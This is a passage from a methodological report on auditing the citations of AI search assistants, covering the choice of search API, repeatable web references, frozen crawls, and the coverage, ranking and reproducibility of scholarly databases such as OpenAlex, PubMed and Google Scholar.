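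The fifth row is the most reassuring for an auditor, because over the whole run the three APIs returned the benchmark's listed source on almost the same number of questions. This check compares only addresses, and it covers all of the agent's searches, not just the first. But it suggests that much of the difference between the APIs was in how much of each page they displayed. An auditor who opens every result and labels the full page should find the three APIs more alike than the agent did, while one who labels only snippets could get a very different set of omissions from each.

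The contradiction figures count evidence against the correct answer, but an audit counts evidence against the assistant's answer. GPT-5.4 was wrong on about three-quarters of these questions. In those cases, a source that supports the correct answer is adverse evidence, and a source that contradicts it may well agree with the assistant. The balance of sources also varied by API. Brave returned 97 supporting and 89 contradicting results, counting repeats, while Tavily returned 31 and 58 and Firecrawl 27 and 70. An auditor counting snippets would have seen a nearly even split with Brave but a majority of more than two to one against the correct answer with Firecrawl.

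Although the totals were similar, the agent also answered different questions correctly with each API. It got only 10 questions right with all three, 12 with exactly two and 22 with just one. That makes 44 questions answered correctly with at least one API, compared with 26 for the best single one. Reaching 44 in practice would require knowing which answer to trust. Some of the gain may also be chance, since running the same API twice would probably produce some different correct answers, and the experiment had no repeat runs to measure this.

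Soni and colleagues did find a difference in accuracy. On the validation questions of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, their agent scored 57.0% with Brave, 58.2% with Exa and 64.2% with Tavily. They attribute Tavily's lead mainly to a feature that has a language model write one answer from all the results. Selvam and Ghosh switched that feature off, which may be why Tavily had no such lead in their experiment, though the questions and the agent also differed.

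Naming a search API is therefore not enough to describe it, just as naming BM25 is not enough without its settings. An audit should also report the country and language, any date or safe-search filter, the number of results, and whether the text came from the page or from a model. For Google or Bing, it should also report the city, the device, and whether the results came from a browser or from a company that copies them.

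## Keeping a web reference repeatable: changing indexes, lost access and frozen crawls

Even if an audit report states the engine, city, device and every filter, an auditor who repeats the search a month later may get a different reference set. *Domain-specific information retrieval* (2026), a survey of specialist search, lists three expectations for a repeatable search: a person who repeats a query later should get the same results, a colleague should get them too, and a search strategy published with a systematic review should lead to a fixed set of documents. Commercial web search guarantees none of these, but an audit needs all three because the AI company may dispute an omission long after the search.

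### What changes between two searches

Web pages can disappear or change quickly. BrowseComp, the set of hard-to-find questions behind BrowseComp-Plus, dates from 2025. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, reports that by 2026 a substantial share of those questions had become unsolvable because pages had vanished or changed. *LongSearchEval* (2026) warns anyone rechecking an agent's citations that a page can also redirect to another address or start blocking visitors.

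Search results can change even when the pages stay the same. The image-search benchmark *VistaHop* (2026) gets its Google results through Serper, which gives no version number for the ranking. If the no-benefit trial falls from 8th place to 14th, an auditor can't tell whether Google revised its ranking rule or indexed six new pages that rank higher.

*When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026), which tests agents that search with Tavily, treats each score as an average over Tavily's changing results. It advises running all the agents in a comparison within the same short period and saving the raw search responses. This advice also applies to audits, because if an auditor checks one assistant in March and another in June, changes in the reference retriever's results may cause part of the difference in their scores.

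### Lost access to Bing and Google

An auditor can also lose access to the reference retriever. Microsoft retired its Bing Search APIs on August 11, 2025, although large customers such as DuckDuckGo reportedly kept their access (Thurrott, *Microsoft is Retiring Bing Search APIs*). Microsoft directs everyone else to Grounding with Bing Search, which passes web results to a language model and gives the customer the model's summary with links. The auditor therefore gets another assistant's citations instead of the ranked list needed to calculate recall at k.

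The terms of this replacement are a further obstacle. Microsoft's *Terms of Use for Grounding with Bing Search* (2025), in the version for customers of its enterprise products, forbid using the output to "train, evaluate or improve any AI Model". They allow customers to store output only as part of their own work product, and forbid building a database of it as a substitute for the service. An audit of an AI assistant looks very much like an evaluation of an AI model, so an auditor would be wise to get written permission first, even though an audit report is arguably a work product.

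Google's *Custom Search JSON API* page states that the service, which returns search results to software, takes no new customers and will end on January 1, 2027. Existing customers get 100 free queries a day and can buy more at $5 per 1,000, up to 10,000 a day. Customers who need no more than 50 domains can move to another Google product, but an auditor would then have to choose the domains before searching for evidence. For the whole index, Google's *Evolving Programmable Search Engine* offers only a form to register interest. heise online's *Google is discontinuing its free web search index for developers* reports that applicants get an individual quote and that Google publishes no prices. *Generative Engine Optimization*, one of the Google comparisons described earlier, took its top ten from Google's Programmable Search, so anyone who wants to repeat it after January 1, 2027 will probably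 need a different source of results.

Many auditors will turn to companies that copy Google's results page, such as SerpApi, but two US lawsuits could affect that option. Google sued SerpApi in December 2025 under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which bans circumventing technical protection of copyrighted works. In *Why we're taking legal action against SerpApi's unlawful scraping*, DeLaine Prado (2025) accused the company of getting around security measures that protect other people's copyrighted content in search results. The main measure is SearchGuard, which blocks automated visitors.

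The judge permanently dismissed Google's claims about results with no copyrighted content but let Google rewrite its claims about results with licensed images, according to Search Engine Journal's *Court Dismisses Google's DMCA Claims Against SerpApi*. In November 2026 she dismissed the rewritten complaint too, because it hadn't adequately alleged that the content was creative enough for copyright protection (Weld, 2026, *Google Falls Short In Renewed SerpApi Scraping Suit*). She gave Google until November 30 to try again and did not rule that the scraping was lawful (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*).

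In the other case, a different court allowed most of Reddit's DMCA claims against SerpAPI and Perplexity to go forward. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), explains that Reddit had described specific terms of its license with Google, while Google had alleged only that it held licenses. The court also found it plausible that Perplexity had itself circumvented SearchGuard by using SerpAPI's tool, because Perplexity set the parameters and ran the queries, much as an auditor using SerpAPI does. Both rulings decided only whether the complaints could proceed, so they don't settle whether an auditor may use scraped results. Access could also end for technical reasons, as Schwartz notes that Google already seems to be stopping many scrapers in other ways.

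### European indexes

A European Union decision of July 2026 requires Google to share anonymised ranking, query, click and view data with other search engines from January 2027, according to IT-Online's *Europe requires Google to share data* (2026). The decision will be of limited help to auditors. It doesn't cover the index itself, and Google has asked the EU's General Court to annul and suspend it, as IO+'s *European search API staan fills gap left by Google and Microsoft* (2026) reports. Auditors could use staan, a search API from the European search companies Qwant and Ecosia, as a reference, but its index is still far from complete.

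The Open Web Index, a publicly funded European project, is more useful for repeatable audits because researchers can download it. In February 2026 it held about 10.7 billion documents from 75 million domains (Granitzer, 2026, *Building an Open Index of the Web on HPC Infrastructure*). The project publishes new pieces of the index daily, sorted by date, language and topic. An auditor can save the relevant pieces, run BM25 on them and repeat the search years later. The project also hosts a search service for people who don't want to download anything.

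Granitzer acknowledges that the index is not yet a finished product, that nobody runs it around the clock, and that it would have to grow about twentyfold to match a commercial one. OpenWebSearch.eu's *The Open Web Index in a nutshell* describes it as a beta-stage pilot, available for research projects after registration.

### When to run the reference search

Suppose the assistant answered the standing-desk question on March 1, but the auditor ran the reference search on June 1. On March 1, the search would have returned three relevant documents that the assistant didn't cite: two trials and a hospital's review. By June, the hospital has taken down its review and a new trial has come out, so the auditor still counts three omissions. That count includes the new trial, which was published after the assistant answered, and leaves out the review that the assistant could have cited. The auditor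 can't detect either error from the total because it is the same as it would have been on March 1. If the new trial found no benefit, the auditor would even record it as adverse evidence that the assistant omitted.

The simplest solution is to send the question to the assistant and the reference retriever within minutes of each other and save everything both return. The two searches still won't be identical, since even simultaneous Google searches differed slightly in tests by Grossman and colleagues, but they won't be separated by months of change.

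An auditor who investigates an old answer can't do this and has to limit the search to documents published before the answer. *SciHazard* (2026), a safety benchmark, for example, limits Serper results to those dated April 15, 2026 or earlier. It also saves each complete response under a key made from the query, search settings and date filter. Later runs read the saved response and contact Serper only if none exists for that key.

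A date filter reduces the first error but not the second, because it can't bring back pages that have since disappeared. A web archive may have a copy of the hospital's review, but the auditor usually needs the review's web address to find it. The filter can also let newer evidence through if someone added a paragraph in April to a page dated 2023, so the auditor still has to check each page's content.

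The date filter also does not restore the old ranking. A trial that ranked 40th in March may reach the top ten by June because other sites have linked to it, and it will still pass the filter because it was published before the answer. The auditor would then blame the assistant for missing a document that a search on March 1 would have ranked far below the cutoff.

If a trial came out the evening before the assistant answered, search engines may not have crawled it yet. An auditor could separately list documents published within, say, two weeks before the answer, as long as the auditor sets that window before seeing the results. For a trial with both a preprint and a journal version, the right publication date is that of the earlier version if it already contained the finding.

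Saved responses make an audit repeatable only for the queries the auditor has already run. If the AI company objects that a query was worded unfairly and proposes new wording, the auditor has to run the new query on the live engine, which by then has changed. With a saved corpus, the auditor can run the new query on that instead.

### Frozen crawls as references

A *frozen crawl* is a saved copy of part of the web from a particular period. BrowseComp-Plus uses a small one built around its own questions, so it is a poor source for questions on other topics. The collections below are much broader.

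| Collection | Date of crawl | Size | Languages | Search available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClueWeb22-B, English part | 2022 | about 87 million pages | English | DeepResearchGym |
| FineWeb, latest snapshot in DeepResearchGym | December 2024 | over 180 million documents | English | DeepResearchGym |
| Common Crawl, February 2026 | February 6–19, 2026 | 2.1 billion pages | many | none; the auditor must build an index |
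| Open Web Index | ongoing; size as of February 2026 | about 10.7 billion documents | many; 39% English | downloadable index and hosted search |

*DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) introduces a free search service over the first two collections, ClueWeb22-B and FineWeb. ClueWeb22-B contains pages that a commercial search engine scored as important, mostly from well-known sites, so it shares commercial search's bias towards popular pages. FineWeb is a cleaned version of Common Crawl, a free public archive of web crawls. Its filters remove duplicates and low-quality text, which helps with furniture blogs but could also remove a badly formatted trial report. Neither collection can contain a trial from 2026.

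The raw Common Crawl files are newer and give more information about what is missing. For the February 2026 crawl, Common Crawl (2026) publishes an index of addresses and separate files of robots.txt rules and unsuccessful responses, which an auditor can use to check whether a publisher blocked the crawler or a page failed to load. A paywalled article may still appear as a successful page that contains only the abstract. Common Crawl reports that 626 million of the addresses, or about 30%, were new to its crawls, so a page's absence from one crawl is weak evidence that it wasn't online.

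A frozen corpus still needs a ranking method, and DeepResearchGym uses MiniCPM-Embedding-Light, a dense retriever that reads up to 8,192 tokens per document. It may have the position and length effects common in dense retrievers. Because the corpus is so large, the service uses approximate search. At the most thorough setting Ning and colleagues tested, this returned about 95% of the top ten documents from an exact search. An auditor who needs the other 5% can download the corpus and run an exact search.

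For a set of test questions, the service's first 100 results included about 78% of the pages that Bing users had clicked. That is a reasonable result for the retriever, but it doesn't measure gaps in the corpus, because the clicks came only from pages in ClueWeb22. If the no-benefit trial is missing from the crawl, its absence doesn't lower this figure.

A frozen corpus makes searches far more repeatable, though programs can still introduce small differences. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) reran 147 logged database calls on a frozen collection of Slovak web pages and got the same set of results for 144. The other three differed because of ties at the cutoff.

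### How results from a frozen crawl compare with live search

Ning and colleagues tested whether research agents perform similarly with live search and a frozen crawl. They took 1,000 complex questions from Bing's logs, choosing the ones where users had clicked the most documents. Each agent wrote one set of reports using its usual commercial search API and another using the frozen crawl, ClueWeb22-B. A language model checked how many of the main points from the clicked pages each report covered, and how well the cited sources supported its claims.

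| Agent | Main points covered, live search | Main points covered, frozen crawl | Citation support, live search | Citation support, frozen crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher | 60.6% | 64.7% | 89.1% | 85.4% |
| OpenDeepSearch | 32.9% | 42.8% | 85.9% | 81.3% |
| HuggingFace DeepSearch | 33.0% | 35.2% | – | – |

HuggingFace DeepSearch cited almost nothing, so its citation scores mean little. Ning and colleagues conclude that the frozen crawl is a reliable substitute for research because the agents mostly kept their ranking. That seems fair for GPT-Researcher, which led clearly in both conditions. But the other two agents were level with live search and almost eight points apart with the frozen crawl, so an evaluator could have reported either a tie or a clear winner between them, depending on which search the agents used.

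The frozen crawl probably had an advantage on coverage because the main points came from pages in ClueWeb22. An agent would have received no credit for finding some important pages on the live web in 2025, because nobody could have clicked them in 2022.

Scores for individual questions agreed less well than the averages. Agreement was weakest for citation support, so an agent that scored well on a question with live search might score badly on the same question with the frozen crawl. Some of this disagreement is presumably ordinary variation between runs of the same agent. Even so, the results suggest that a frozen crawl is safer for comparing averages over many questions than for judging one answer. They are only indirect evidence about omission audits, because the experiment compared finished reports, while an audit depends on which documents each search returns.

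### Comparing versions or showing what users could find

Researchers disagree about whether to test agents on the live web. *TimeWarp* (2026) argues against using it to measure how agents cope with change, because the correct answers can change during the test, nobody can control the updates, and sites increasingly block automated visitors. *Do Data Agents Need Semantic Metadata?* (2026) favors the live web. It uses a benchmark's questions but deliberately leaves out the benchmark's fixed documents, so that agents have to deal with the disorder of the real web and find newly published data. *Deep Research Agents*, a survey by Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), adds that even a corpus with periodic updates handles fast-changing and obscure topics poorly.

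The better choice for a citation audit depends on what the auditor controls. An AI company can connect two versions of its assistant to the same frozen crawl, so that both search the same documents with the same ranking. If the second version cites fewer of the relevant trials over many questions and repeated runs, the assistant must be the cause.

An outside auditor usually can't do this, because a commercial assistant searches the live web. Suppose the auditor takes 20 trials from a frozen crawl and finds that the assistant cited eight of them in January and five in June. The assistant may have become worse, or three of the trials may have gone offline. The frozen crawl doesn't show which happened, so the auditor has to check which trials were still available in June. The assistant would also get no credit for citing a better trial that appeared after the crawl.

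A live search from the day of the answer is more direct evidence of whether a user could have found the missing trial then. An auditor who has the resources for both could keep a set of known trials to track changes over time and run a live search with every answer. If the two methods give different results for an omission, the saved pages will often show why.

### What to archive

The archive should let someone else check each omission after the web has changed:

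- **The assistant's answer:** the question, full answer, citations, model name and time, with the text of every cited page.
- **A live search:** the provider, exact query, all settings and filters, the time, and the complete response, including each result's rank, address, title and snippet.
- **A frozen crawl:** its name, version and list of documents, plus the search software, ranking settings, embedding model if there is one, and rule for ties.
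- **The pages behind the labels:** the text the auditor saw, the passage that justified each label, and any redirect, login page or error.

The auditor should save pages on the same day, because a list of links is little help once the hospital has removed its review. A copy of each publisher's robots.txt file from that day is also worth keeping, since it may explain why the assistant couldn't cite a page.

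Publishing the archive is harder than keeping it. Copyright and data protection law limit what people may do with web data. *Legal Open euRopean wEb iNdex (LOREN)* (2026) analyzes these limits for the Open Web Index. A search service's terms may add further limits, as Microsoft's do.

*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) offers a workable compromise. It froze a corpus of 1,062 research papers and gave it a *hash*, a short code computed from the content that changes if the content does. It releases a list of the papers and a program that rebuilds the corpus from public sources, without republishing the papers themselves. The program works only while those sources stay online, and the hash shows whether the rebuilt corpus matches the original. An auditor could publish the same kind of list for the standing-desk documents and, where the law and the search provider's terms allow it, keep the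 full pages privately in case the company disputes an omission.

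## Scholarly databases: what they cover and how they order results

Trials of standing desks appear in journals, so an auditor could search a scholarly database rather than the open web. This would remove the four shop pages and furniture blogs from the reference set. Most records also have a DOI, a permanent identifier that makes it easy to match papers across two lists. But every database has its own rules for which works to include and which to show first, and either set of rules can keep the no-benefit trial out of the auditor's top ten.

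### How a work gets into each database

| Database | How works enter | What a topic search matches | Default order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Scholar | a crawler collects them from publishers, repositories, universities and other sites | full text | relevance, with heavy weight on citations |
| Scopus | Elsevier selects journals and other sources | title, abstract and keywords | newest first |
| Web of Science | Clarivate selects journals and other sources | title, abstract and keywords | relevance, from matching words |
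| OpenAlex | software combines open records from many sources | title, abstract and keywords, with full text as an option | relevance, with a limited bonus for citations |
| Semantic Scholar | software collects papers from publishers and open archives | title, abstract, authors, venue and year | relevance, learned partly from clicks |
| PubMed | a US government library indexes biomedical literature | title, abstract, authors and other parts of the record | relevance, learned partly from clicks |

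Elsevier sells Scopus by subscription, and Clarivate sells Web of Science the same way. Zheng, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex*, note that both databases over-represent Western and English-language research and often leave out preprints and papers that exist only in repositories. *Coverage and metadata availability of African publications in OpenAlex* cites earlier research which found that both cover journals from sub-Saharan Africa less well than those from any other region.

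Coverage also depends on the subject. *Do Google Scholar, Scopus and the Web of Science speak your language?* reports that in 2016, Web of Science had only 23% of the citations that Google Scholar had for a sample of social scientists, and 7% for humanities scholars. For Scopus, the figures were 30% and 11%. These figures are ten years old and count citations instead of papers, so they don't measure today's gap in coverage. In a more recent collection of environmental research, *Mapping large bodies of research in environmental sciences* found most of the studies in Scopus and OpenAlex and somewhat fewer in Web of Science.

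Comparing the number of results shows very little about databases' coverage. *The Therapeutic Landscape of Nausea and Vomiting of Pregnancy and Hyperemesis Gravidarum* ran nearly the same query in three databases and got 1,182 documents from Web of Science, 1,227 from PubMed and 2,044 from Scopus. The first two totals are close, but as the review acknowledges, that doesn't establish that the two databases returned the same papers.

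### Where OpenAlex has more than Scopus, and where it has less

OpenAlex is free and has more than 260 million records, so it is the obvious choice for an auditor without a university's subscriptions. Lovakov and Sterligov (2026), in *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications*, compared it with Scopus in October 2026 by counting everything each database listed for 2,032 leading journals from 2020 to 2025. OpenAlex listed more items for 81% of the journals.

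Many of the extra items are not full studies. OpenAlex lists 48,362 items for the journal *Cancer Research*, while Scopus lists 2,562. Lovakov and Sterligov attribute such gaps partly to conference abstracts and posters in supplementary issues, as well as obituaries, interviews and book reviews. Scopus lists more items than OpenAlex for some journals: 334 against 6 for the *Harvard Law Review*, 2,022 against 91 for the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and 8,575 against 6,622 for the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Some of the missing papers may be in OpenAlex under the wrong journal or year. An auditor who relies on a few key journals should still check each journal's coverage before trusting the database.

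The second half of the comparison covered 639 journals for which the two totals agreed to within about 5%. In these, OpenAlex had 6.8% fewer links than Scopus between papers and the 200 German institutions in the study. The shortfall was generally largest in medicine, reaching 36.3% in haematology. The papers themselves were nearly always in OpenAlex. The researchers checked 4,645 links that only Scopus had, from the journals and institutions with the largest gaps, and failed to find the paper in OpenAlex in just four cases.

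The missing institution links hardly affect a search by topic, but they can leave a search by country badly incomplete, because OpenAlex works out a paper's country from its authors' institutions. An auditor searching only for German trials of standing desks would miss every trial whose institution OpenAlex failed to record.

OpenAlex generally dates a paper by the year it first appeared online, while Scopus uses the year of the journal issue. If a trial appeared online in November 2025 and in a journal issue in February 2026, an auditor who filters by Scopus's year would wrongly exclude it when checking an answer from December 2025.

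Zheng and colleagues found that the number of Chinese papers OpenAlex labels as English rose to the US level by 2011 and then fell steeply until 2016. Scopus and Web of Science show steady growth over the same years. The researchers traced the swing to China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the country's largest bibliographic database. About 60% to 70% of OpenAlex's Chinese papers came from CNKI from 2003 to 2011, but the share fell to 34.7% in 2014 and almost to zero by 2016.

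Nearly all of these papers were in Chinese. In a random sample of CNKI papers that OpenAlex labelled as English, 99% had Chinese full text, probably because the software detected the language from translated titles and abstracts. A Chinese trial of standing desks from 2010 could therefore be in OpenAlex while a similar one from 2018 is missing, and a search limited to Chinese-language papers would probably miss the 2010 trial too. Zheng and colleagues used a copy of the database from June 2024, so an auditor should check whether OpenAlex has since corrected any of these problems.

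### Full text, missing abstracts, preprints and retractions

If the no-benefit trial was mainly about sitting time and reports back pain only in a table, a search of titles and abstracts for "back pain" won't find it. Google Scholar might, because it searches the full text, and so might OpenAlex if it has the full text and the auditor chooses the broader search. Full-text searches also return a lot of papers that mention back pain once in the introduction.

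OpenAlex attaches keywords to works and matches them along with the text, so a search can also find papers that use different words from the query. *Search*, OpenAlex's user guide, gives the example of the phrase "antimicrobial resistance", which matches 118,920 works by title and abstract, and 241,167 when keywords are included. The additional works include papers that use "antibiotic resistance" instead, papers in other languages, and papers with no abstract.

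Missing abstracts are a weakness of OpenAlex. It removed many abstracts of paywalled articles after requests from the publishers Springer Nature in 2022 and Elsevier in 2024. Stansfield, Dehdarirad and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Utility of Openalex to Identify Studies for Systematic Reviews*, ran the same searches in July 2024 and March 2025. The later searches missed three relevant studies because their abstracts were no longer in OpenAlex. PubMed still had all three abstracts.

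Preprints matter in an audit because a new result may appear as a preprint months before a journal publishes it. Google Scholar includes preprints but groups each one with its published version. *A comparison of preprint search aggregators* found that limiting a search to preprint servers removes every grouped preprint, and that users can't turn off the grouping. An auditor searching this way for early versions of published trials would miss the grouped preprints and might conclude that none existed.

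An auditor also has to know which papers have been retracted. An assistant shouldn't be penalized for leaving out a retracted trial, but citing one as sound evidence is a serious mistake. *Evaluating Approaches for Identifying Retracted Articles and Retraction Notices*, by Bakker, Reardon and colleagues, used a list of 43,544 retracted papers to test how well eight health databases identified the ones they contained. PubMed's own labels identified 94.6%, but the labels in Embase.com, a large biomedical database, identified 40.6%, and those in the psychology database PsycINFO only 34%. The citation managers EndNote and Zotero rarely did better than 64%. A missing retraction label is therefore fairly good evidence that a paper in PubMed hasn't been retracted, but poor evidence in some other databases.

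### Boolean matching and relevance ranking

A Boolean query combines terms with AND, OR and NOT, for example:

("standing desk" OR "sit-stand workstation") AND ("back pain" OR lumbar)

The query determines which records match, and the database uses a separate rule to order them. Systematic reviewers read every match, so the order doesn't matter to them, but it can affect which records an auditor keeps if they take only the first ten.

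Scopus shows the newest papers first unless the user changes the setting. An auditor who takes the first ten results under this default gets the ten most recent matches, even if they have little to do with back pain. Users can sort by relevance instead, which uses only the text. According to the help page *What does "Relevance" mean in Scopus?*, this ranking depends on how often the query's words occur, how rare they are, where in the record they appear and how close together they are. It leaves out citations and dates because using them would require assumptions about what the user wants.

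By default, Web of Science sorts results by relevance, according to Imperial College London's *Sort and refine your results*. The relevance formula also appears to use only text. Clarivate's *Search Results* describes a score based on how many of the search terms each record contains, with slightly more weight for the title and keywords.

OpenAlex raises a paper's text-match score by up to about 50% based on its citation count. A paper with 100 citations gets a 25% increase, and one with 5,000 gets the maximum. OpenAlex also treats search words with no operator between them as if they were joined by AND. If an auditor pastes in the question about standing desks, a trial that never uses the word "reduce" may not match at all, whereas BM25 in its usual form would only give it a lower score.

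On the OpenAlex website, a model then reorders the top 100 results by how well each one seems to answer the search. It uses only the title, venue, year and type of work, so a finding that appears only in the abstract doesn't affect this reordering. The connectors that let Claude and ChatGPT search OpenAlex also use this model by default, but ordinary software queries don't. An assistant and an auditor could therefore send the same words to the same database and get different top ten results. OpenAlex's *Semantic search* also recommends a separate search by meaning for long descriptions. An audit that uses OpenAlex needs to report which of these searches it ran.

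PubMed has sorted results by Best Match by default since 2020. In *Best Match*, Fiorini, Canese and colleagues (2018) describe how BM25 ranks the matching articles and a machine-learned model then reorders the top 500. They trained the model on clicks from PubMed's search logs. When they removed signals to test their importance, the BM25 score, the publication year and how much people had used the article before mattered most.

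Clicks are an imperfect substitute for relevance. Fiorini and colleagues point out that people often click one result without looking at the rest, so the training data can treat a relevant article as irrelevant. At the time, they also did not correct for people clicking the top result more often simply because it is at the top, so a popular article could keep a high rank partly because it already had one. The US National Library of Medicine, which runs PubMed, states that Best Match is "not designed for comprehensive or systematic searches".

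Semantic Scholar also learned its ranking from clicks, as Feldman (2020) describes in *Building a Better Search Engine for Semantic Scholar*. The system reordered the first 1,000 matches using 22 features, including title match, age and number of citations. Before training, Feldman removed about a third of the data because the clicks didn't seem to make sense. Clicked papers stayed in only if they beat all the unclicked ones on at least one of five measures: citations, recency, or the match with the title, author or venue.

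Removing those clicks improved the results by Feldman's measure, but it also discarded clicks from people who chose an older, little-cited paper with an unremarkable title, perhaps because they needed it. The final test, on 250 queries, required the top results to be in order of either citations or date. Semantic Scholar may have changed its ranking since 2020. If it hasn't, the ranking's design still puts an obscure trial from eight years ago at a disadvantage.

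Google Scholar does not publish its ranking formula. Its description of the ranking lists a document's full text, place of publication, and author, and how often and how recently other scholarly works have cited it, but gives no weights, so outsiders have had to estimate them from the search results.

### What citation weighting pushes down

In 2009, *Google Scholar's Ranking Algorithm* found that citation counts influenced the order of results more than any other factor. It concluded that Google Scholar seemed better for finding standard literature than for finding papers with new or non-mainstream views. In 2016, *Can we use Google Scholar to identify highly-cited documents?* reported a correlation of −0.67 between citations and position for 64,000 documents, so documents with more citations generally appeared nearer the top. That test used a generic query filtered only by year, which gave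 the text little influence on the order, so the correlation is probably weaker for an ordinary question.

A ranking by citations is a sensible reference for checking whether an assistant ignored the best-known evidence. It works badly for finding evidence against a claim, which is often newer than the claim itself.

Under OpenAlex's published figures, citations can put an older paper ahead of an equally relevant new one. Suppose a 2012 trial found that standing desks help and has 100 citations, while a trial published last month found no benefit and has none. If both have a text score of 10, the older trial ends up with 12.5 and the new one stays at 10. OpenAlex limits the citation bonus so that a famous paper that barely matches the query can't outrank a close match. Google Scholar has announced no such limit. Even a limited bonus can determine which trials reach the top ten on a narrow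 question, where a dozen may have similar titles and abstracts.

Older contrary results can also rank low. If researchers cite positive trials more often than negative ones, the negative trials fall in the ranking, and the auditor finds fewer of them to compare the assistant with. The 2009 conclusion about views outside the mainstream rests on this reasoning, not on a test that sorted papers by whether they agreed with the majority.

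Papers in languages other than English face a further obstacle in Google Scholar. In August and September 2020, researchers ran 45 searches that could return documents in several languages, using years, common surnames, and words such as "crisis" that English and Spanish share. Of the non-English documents, 91% ranked below 900th, compared with 3.7% of the English ones. A lack of citations can't fully explain this gap, because the correlation between citation rank and position in the results was 0.97 for English documents but only 0.18 for the others. A highly cited Spanish paper therefore gained very little from its citations.

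The language setting may have contributed, since *Can we use Google Scholar to identify highly-cited documents?* found that documents in the user's interface language rank higher. An auditor looking for Spanish trials should therefore search in Spanish with the interface set to Spanish. Multilingual AI search can have a similar bias. In *All Languages Matter*, Wang, Mo and colleagues found that its rerankers favored English and the language of the query.

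An auditor can avoid most of these effects by reading every match for a narrow Boolean query. If there are too many to read, re-sorting them by date or by a text-only relevance score would at least show which trials ranked lower because of their citation counts.

### How much one database finds, and how much several find

Systematic reviewers measure recall with particular care because a missed trial can change a medical guideline. The team behind a review of diabetic eye screening in five countries searched 26 sources, including databases, search engines and websites, and found 131 relevant records. Stansfield and colleagues then checked how many of those records they could find with fewer sources.

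| Search | Records returned | Relevant records found, out of 131 |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed, Boolean query | 2,854 | 117 (89%) |
| OpenAlex, Boolean queries, July 2024 | 21,747 | 126 (96%) |
| OpenAlex, Boolean queries, March 2025 | 16,573 | 123 (94%) |
| PubMed, then OpenAlex's citation and related-work links | 7,185 | 122 (93%) |

OpenAlex found more than PubMed but required far more reading. About one PubMed result in 24 was relevant, compared with one in 173 for OpenAlex in July 2024. An auditor who can label only a few hundred documents might well do better with PubMed.

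In July 2024, the OpenAlex search found everything that PubMed had found, so PubMed added nothing. By March 2025, the OpenAlex search no longer found the three studies whose abstracts were missing from OpenAlex, and adding the PubMed results would have brought the total back from 123 to 126. It makes practical sense to use two databases because an auditor can't predict which one will lose abstracts next.

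A search can miss records that the database contains. OpenAlex contained 128 of the 131 records, but the July search missed two of those. Neither mentioned a country in its title or abstract, and OpenAlex had no country for their authors, so the search's country filter probably excluded them. Stansfield and colleagues also cite an earlier test in which OpenAlex contained 97% of 860 studies, but following links from a few starting papers found only 19% of them.

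Following citations is also an unreliable way to build a reference set from scratch. *Automated citation searching in systematic review production* tested this method on 27 systematic reviews, using OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. The best run for each review found more than 80% of the included articles for only three reviews, and all of the articles for one. Following citations works better as a supplement. In the eye-screening review, links from the 126 records that OpenAlex had found led to one of the two it had missed.

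The four records still missing after that were an article in a nursing journal, a report, a master's thesis and a preprint. The original team had found the nursing article in CINAHL Plus, a specialist nursing database, and the other three through Google Scholar. So Google Scholar can still be worth searching for theses and reports, despite its faults as a main source.

The 131 records are not a complete list either. Stansfield and colleagues read part of the OpenAlex results and found two eligible studies that all 26 original sources had missed, so the sources may have missed others. The records also cover only one health topic in five mostly English-speaking countries, and PubMed would presumably do much worse on a question about education or law. *Supplementary databases increased literature search coverage beyond PubMed and Embase* also warns that coverage varies between medical specialties.

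Cochrane, best known for its systematic reviews of medical treatments, requires its authors to search several sources, including MEDLINE (the main part of PubMed), its own register of controlled trials, Embase if the authors have access, trial registries, and the reference lists of the studies they include. Some researchers have questioned whether all of these are necessary. Most of the studies in Cochrane reviews are in MEDLINE, and in tests, leaving out the others has generally changed the combined results very little. However, those tests assumed that a search would find every relevant study in the database, which the eye-screening results show is too optimistic.

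How many databases an auditor needs therefore depends on what the audit is meant to show. One good database may be enough to check whether the evidence as a whole contradicts the assistant's answer. Relying on one database is riskier for claiming that the assistant cited every important trial, because a single omission makes that claim false.

### Which databases return the same results twice

In early 2019, researchers ran the same tests on 28 academic search systems. PubMed, Scopus and Web of Science handled AND, OR and NOT correctly and gave repeatable results. Google Scholar failed the tests of AND and OR, and its results changed with the time and place of the search. Semantic Scholar gave repeatable results but failed the test of OR. Failures with OR are a particular problem for an audit because adding "sit-stand workstation" as an alternative to "standing desk" should only add results,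 and in these systems it sometimes didn't.

Google Scholar may have improved. In 2026, *A comparison of preprint search aggregators* found that Boolean queries returned the expected results and that searchers in different places saw the same results. But it tested location only once, which is weak evidence against the earlier failures. Google Scholar also lacked features that reviewers need, such as an exact count of results, bulk export and a search limited to abstracts.

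OpenAlex is changing quickly too. The review *OpenAlex* listed truncation (searching for "desk*" to match "desk" and "desks") and proximity search among the features missing from the OpenAlex website. OpenAlex's current guide describes both features for queries sent by software. An auditor should check the documentation on the day of the search, since an assessment from the previous year may be wrong.

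Published searches can be hard to repeat, even in databases with reliable Boolean search. In *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, two people independently repeated 45 database searches from ten reviews. Of the 43 searches for which the original number of records was available, one person's count differed from the original by more than 10% in 25, and the other's in 21. Some difference is normal because databases grow, but the two people's counts also differed from each other by more than 10% in 14 of the 45 searches, although both had worked from the same published description.

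Evidence reviews often document their searches less thoroughly when they use Google or Google Scholar. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* found that about 64% of 308 reviews that used them for keyword searches gave only minimal details, such as the search terms or the date.

An auditor should therefore archive the query, its settings, and the identifiers of every record returned. OpenAlex also regularly releases downloadable copies of its whole database, which an auditor can save and use as a frozen crawl of the scholarly literature. Lovakov and Sterligov, who used live queries, published their code so that others could repeat the comparison, but they warn that their results cannot be reproduced exactly because both databases change constantly.

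### Trials that nobody published

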